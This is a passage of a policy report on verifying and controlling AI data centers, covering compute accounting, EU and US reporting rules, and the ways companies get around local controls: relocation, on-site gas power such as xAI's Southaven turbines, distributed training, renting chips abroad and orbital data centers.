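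Where a country builds its AI data centers also affects how easily others can inspect them. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting them in sensitive military facilities. Biden's and Trump's orders both offered developers military land, so a policy meant to speed up construction could make a later agreement harder to verify.

Checking what known chips are doing is a much bigger task. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which an operator records how it used its chips and inspectors confirm enough of the record to rule out a forbidden training run. For example, a site with 20,000 H100s has 14.4 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If inspectors confirm that 90 percent went to permitted work, 1.44 million chip-hours remain unverified.

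How much unexplained GPU time is acceptable depends on the agreement. The strictest proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 working at 40 percent of its rated speed would need about 700,000 hours to perform that many, so the unexplained time would be enough to reach that limit twice. The loosest proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, and the same unexplained time would cover 0.2 percent of a run that size.

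To confirm the record, inspectors could repeat part of the work in a data center that both countries trust and check that they get the same result. No such data center existed when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and inspectors would need access to the code and the model, which may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' text questions, but the groups would exchange results too slowly to work together on a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code.

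### Would reporting rules close the gap?

Governments could learn much of this by requiring operators to report it. A 2024 European Commission regulation requires operators to report on every data center with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, enough for only about 140 of NVIDIA's current accelerators. The EU's database could therefore include sites far too small for satellites to find reliably. The database covers energy, water and the reuse of waste heat, because its purpose is to rate sustainability.

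Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, report that only 36 percent of eligible data centers, about 770, had submitted the required data. The Commission considered only 80 percent of that data reliable. Because most eligible data centers had not reported, a missing report is weak evidence that an operator has something to hide.

The public can't see the figures for individual sites. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation*, a blog post by British barristers, explains that the European Commission sees all the data, each member state sees the data for its own territory, and everyone else sees only national and EU totals. Schmidt and Joyner found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the clause keeping site data confidential, and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. An EU official replied that the Commission had,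 as usual, analyzed the feedback it received and adopted a text that reflected it.

Microsoft argued for secrecy because competitors could use a site's electricity and traffic figures to see where demand was growing, and attackers could use its bandwidth to work out how much traffic would overwhelm it. It also worried about drawing attention to confidential sites that hold government data. These concerns are reasonable, but they don't apply equally to every figure. A site's annual electricity use doesn't reveal its bandwidth, and anyone can already estimate the power of the largest sites from satellite images. Landmark Chambers argues that the blanket rule probably conflicts with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information, because authorities are supposed to weigh the interests case by case.

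*MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to scrap the clause. In September, the Commission proposed a rating scheme that would publish some information about individual sites. The first labels should appear in 2027, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The labels would cover resource use, waste heat, on-site clean power and flexibility, none of which identifies an AI developer.

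The quarterly reports required by the U.S. Senate version of the Sanders bill would be public. The Energy Secretary could check them with subpoenas and inspections, and make future permits depend on compliance. The reports would have to list a site's agreements with utilities and governments and the "financial vehicles" involved in running it, which could help outsiders trace who is behind the site.

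A reporting rule written for AI would also need to cover the number and type of accelerators and the main tenants. Companies would object more strongly to publishing these details than to publishing their electricity use, because a competitor could learn how fast a developer was expanding. A government could keep the details confidential and still use them to choose sites for inspection, but then residents and journalists couldn't compare the reports with what they see, as people in Memphis did with the turbines.

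## Can companies avoid these controls by moving, making their own power or spreading out?

A reporting rule or any other condition on a site binds a company only while it needs the site. The host can't demand more than the company would lose by switching to its next-best option. The company can build somewhere else, generate its own power, split its work between sites or rent another company's computers, and one day it might put computers in orbit. Each option avoids some authorities but leaves the company subject to others.

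### Where do refused projects go?

In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The refusal led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs much less water. But the developer kept the site, which was in the surrounding county, and the city lost its say over the project. Developers elsewhere are finding ways to proceed outside local jurisdiction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026).

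Refusals can also push data centers across a national border. After Singapore stopped approving them in 2019, many companies built in Johor, the Malaysian state next door. The research firm DC Byte counted about 10 MW of capacity there in 2021 and more than 1,300 MW in 2024, including sites still in planning or under construction. Johor would have attracted some of this capacity anyway, because it has cheap land and demand for AI grew quickly in those years.

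These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. To find out, researchers would have to follow every project that a group of towns refused and record whether, where and when it reappeared. Nobody has published such a study of AI data centers.

### What happened when China banned Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is a clearer example because China shut down a whole industry at once. Miners run specialized computers that make huge numbers of guesses, and a correct guess earns new bitcoins. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates miners' locations from their internet addresses, put 46 percent of the world's mining in China in April 2021. Chinese authorities began closing mines the next month. By early July, the network's total computing power had fallen by about half, but it recovered by the end of the year. In January 2022, the United States had 38 percent of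 the world's mining and Kazakhstan had 13 percent.

China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining moved a lot of mining abroad but reduced the world total for only about half a year. China still had an estimated 21 percent of that total in January 2022, presumably from miners operating in secret. That same month Kazakhstan, where some miners had moved, ran short of electricity and cut miners off, so some had to move again.

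AI companies could not move existing data centers as quickly as Bitcoin miners moved theirs. A mining machine from 2021 used about 3 kilowatts, roughly as much as one of NVIDIA's current accelerators, but it could run in a ventilated shipping container with an ordinary internet connection. Accelerators need liquid cooling and very fast links to one another. Moving American accelerators to another country can also require a US license.

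New capacity is much easier to redirect, because a company can send its next chips to another country. Operators replace chips about every four years, so a country that drove AI companies away could lose much of its useful compute within a few years, even if the companies left their existing machines in place.

### Moving computing instead of electricity

In *Moving bits instead of watts*, Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026) modeled how far relocation could go if data centers were built wherever conditions suited them best. They mapped 12,445 existing data center clusters, used four IEA scenarios for growth to 2030, and estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions. Their model chose the sites that minimized cost and delay, within limits on power, water, land and fiber access, and sent computing work there over fiber.

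If every region only expanded its own power supply, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity would still be waiting for a connection in 2030. Relocation could bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity online. In the slow-growth scenario, relocation would also cut construction costs by 46 percent, from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt of computing power.

For a site with 100 MW of computing power, that would save $810 million. But the higher figure is for data centers that don't relocate and build their own power plants, so the saving over an ordinary grid-connected site would be smaller. Both figures also exclude the cost of chips. If the chips cost $4 billion, relocation would reduce the total cost by about 14 percent.

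The model requires most services to respond within 100 milliseconds, including 5 for processing. A round trip through fiber takes 0.010 milliseconds per kilometer, and Qu and colleagues add 20 percent because cables don't run straight. A data center can therefore serve users up to about 7,900 kilometers away:

(100 − 5) ÷ (0.010 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

A data center in Quebec could serve both Los Angeles and London. In Qu and colleagues' model, a 50-millisecond limit on latency raises the share of capacity still facing delays by only about 3 percent. The model keeps 5 percent of computing near users for tasks such as controlling robots. It sets no limit on fiber capacity, which is reasonable on most routes because only about half of undersea cable capacity is in use. It also leaves out data security rules, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that relocation on this scale would require countries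 to remove barriers to data flows.

Canada receives 47 percent of the relocated capacity in the slow-growth scenario and 29 percent in the fastest one, where suitable sites become scarcer. The provinces would have to agree. British Columbia already rations power for AI, and Quebec's utility wants to charge data centers about double the industrial rate. American companies could avoid the queue in Virginia but would then have to bargain with a few provinces that have many other applicants.

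### Generating power on-site

A company can also stay where it is and make its own electricity. Gas arrives by pipeline, turbines or engines turn it into power, and batteries absorb sudden changes in demand. If the data center draws nothing from the public grid, the utility has no upgrades to study and the company doesn't have to join the queue.

Fuel cells produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit much less smog-forming pollution. In July 2025, the American supplier Bloom Energy said it expected to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. New nuclear plants take far longer and need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a company that chose one to avoid its utility would face a much stricter regulator.

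Anthropic ordered 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, or $200 million per 100 MW. A reliable on-site plant needs 30 to 70 percent spare capacity, which raises the cost to $260–340 million before fuel. If a year's delay costs $550 million, the generators would pay for themselves by saving six or seven months, and recent projects with on-site gas saved about a year. But a company that hasn't ordered turbines yet may do better to wait for a grid connection.

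### xAI's power plant in Mississippi

xAI, now part of SpaceX, has tested how many rules a company can avoid in this way. The grid couldn't supply Colossus 2 in Memphis on xAI's schedule, so the company installed gas turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, as Gaffney describes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no air permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than a year, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

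In March 2026, the state issued a permit for 41 turbines totaling 1.2 GW. About 20 turbines were already running by then (E&E News, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). By July, regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, more than double the number xAI had acknowledged. The company agreed that month to remove them all (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*), which it expected to take about a year (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*).

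The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued in April under the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers, estimates that 27 of the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Stricter federal rules begin at 100 tons. The NAACP is asking the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require better pollution controls and impose penalties.

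The US Justice Department sided with xAI, arguing that shutting down Colossus 2's power source would threaten AI innovation and national security. The court refused to end the case. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's advice did not bind the court.

Fines alone probably wouldn't have deterred xAI. The maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation, or $3.4 million a day if the court treated each of the 27 turbines as one violation. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centers earn $10–12 million per megawatt a year, so the 495 MW from those turbines could support revenue of $14–16 million a day. xAI may also face $6.1 million in fines over water permits (*SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines*, 2026), less than half a day of that revenue.

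A court order to switch off the turbines would do far more damage. MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) reports the defense's argument that an abrupt loss of power would largely stop xAI's chatbot, Grok, from working. Other data centers can fall back on their generators when the grid fails, but Colossus 2 would be losing its generators. By avoiding the utility, xAI became much more dependent on its air permits.

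That dependence will continue. In November, Mississippi's permit board upheld its approval of the 41 permanent turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). But by Epoch AI's usual ratios, Colossus 2 needs 1.5 to 1.7 GW at full load, more than the 1.2 GW those turbines can supply. xAI will have to get the rest from the grid or apply for more permits. It has also announced two more data centers in Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

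xAI's first Memphis data center may show a technical limit too. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a blog post about a CNBC film, reports that the data center's changing demand damaged its turbines. xAI then returned to the grid and kept gas and batteries as backup.

### Laws for off-grid data centers

Some states have made it easier for data centers to get power without a utility. A 2025 New Hampshire law exempts electricity suppliers from utility regulation if they stay off the grid. West Virginia lets private power networks serve large data centers and stops counties from limiting those centers. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton proposed a federal exemption for off-grid suppliers.

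These measures remove oversight by electricity regulators but leave the Clean Air Act in place. They are also less useful to a company that wants the grid as backup. According to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*, FERC ordered grid operators in June 2026 to address data centers with their own power plants. A site with even a partial grid connection could therefore still face conditions. An off-grid gas plant also needs a pipeline, and FERC has to approve new pipelines that cross state lines.

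### Can a company split a training run between distant sites?

During ordinary training, each group of chips works through its share of the data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters (its internal numbers). The groups then combine their adjustments before starting the next step. Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 16 terabits after every step. Over a link that carries one terabit a second, this takes 16 seconds. If the calculations for a step take 10 seconds and the chips can't work during the transfer, they are idle more than half the time.

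The main obstacle is the amount of data rather than the distance, so newer methods exchange data less often. With DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the two sites combined their changes every 100 steps, they would lose 16 of every 1,016 seconds, or less than 2 percent.

In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged data 500 times less often than usual without making the model worse. But the largest model had only 400 million parameters. The groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so a developer may need extra computing to reach the same quality, especially when training across many sites.

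Several groups have used related methods to train models over the ordinary internet. One of the largest, Covenant-72B, appeared in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, roughly a thousand times as many. Training runs over the ordinary internet are therefore still far smaller than those of the leading developers.

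Large companies can do much more with private fiber. Google has trained Gemini models across several data centers, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia so they can work together. In October 2025, Epoch AI judged that developers could spread a 10 GW training run across about two dozen American sites.

Each of those sites would use around 400 MW, so each would still need permits and a major power supply. Splitting a run lets a company use spare power in many places and prevents any one town from stopping the run. But a national rule would still apply if it counted connected sites together, as the Sanders bill does for sites under common control.

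### Renting computers in another country

A developer can avoid needing permits for its own data center by renting servers from a company that already has them. In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, the *Wall Street Journal* reported. They used the data on the drives to train AI on about 300 rented servers with NVIDIA chips. The chips never entered China, so the company didn't need an American license to import them.

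Renting 20,000 new AI chips for 90 days at $10 an hour each would cost about $430 million. A customer can rent a few chips within minutes but may have to book 20,000 long in advance. Developers that rent often depend on a competitor for computing power instead of on a zoning board for permission to build.

When a developer rents computing power abroad, its own government, the host country and the data center operator's home country can all still restrict what it rents. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of chips and so cover cases like the one in Malaysia.

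### How close are data centers in orbit?

Orbital data centers are still experimental. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with one H100 chip and used it to train a tiny language model. *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $250 million to run inference in orbit, but may struggle to book launches after SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket retires in 2028. Starcloud also plans to send a prototype to lunar orbit in 2028, according to *Starcloud’s AI computing payload will get a ride to lunar orbit* (Boyle, 2026).

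SpaceX has designed a 150-kilowatt computing satellite called AI1. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes its economics as unproven. Computing satellites could arrive by 2027, according to Griessel's *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* (2026). But one of NVIDIA's current racks needs more than 150 kilowatts. Even if all the satellite's power went to accelerators, it could run only 47, so matching a 100-megawatt data center would take more than 400 satellites.

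Towns and utilities couldn't block a data center in orbit, but national governments would have more control over it than over most data centers on the ground. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to authorize and continually supervise their companies' activities in space. A company also needs a launch license and permission to use radio frequencies.

### Which controls can companies avoid most easily?

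| Route | Cost | Delay | Authority it avoids | Authority that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another site in the same country | Varies; sometimes nothing | From none to a year or more | The town or state that refused | The new host and national government |
| A site abroad | Varies; construction may be cheaper | About 2 to 3.5 years from approval to operation | Siting and grid rules at home | The new host, chip export rules and the company's home government |
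| On-site gas | $260–340 million per 100 MW, before fuel | About 18 months from approval; longer without turbines on order | The electric utility | Zoning boards, environmental regulators and courts |
| Several linked sites | Extra fiber and some lost efficiency | As long as the slowest site it needs | Any one local authority | National rules and each site's permits |
| Renting | About $430 million for 20,000 new chips for 90 days | Minutes to years | Siting authorities | The operator and the governments over it and the customer |
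| Orbit | Unknown at scale | First SpaceX satellites possibly in 2027 | Towns and utilities | The government that licenses the launch |

Local refusals are the easiest to avoid, although a company that only switches to on-site power still faces the same zoning board. Grid rules have less effect on companies with their own turbines, but those companies need air permits. Export controls on chips still affect a company that builds abroad, but they affect one that rents much less. Conditions on the use of federal land are also easy to avoid, because a developer can choose private land or rent. An order to the developer itself, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, can apply wherever the developer's computers are.

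These routes would be much harder for the whole industry to use at once. One company can find spare turbines, a willing county or some unused chips to rent, but if every company tried, turbine waits would lengthen, chip rental prices would rise and the best sites would fill up. A single town therefore has little power over a large developer, but a rule covering most of the world's good sites could be expensive to avoid.
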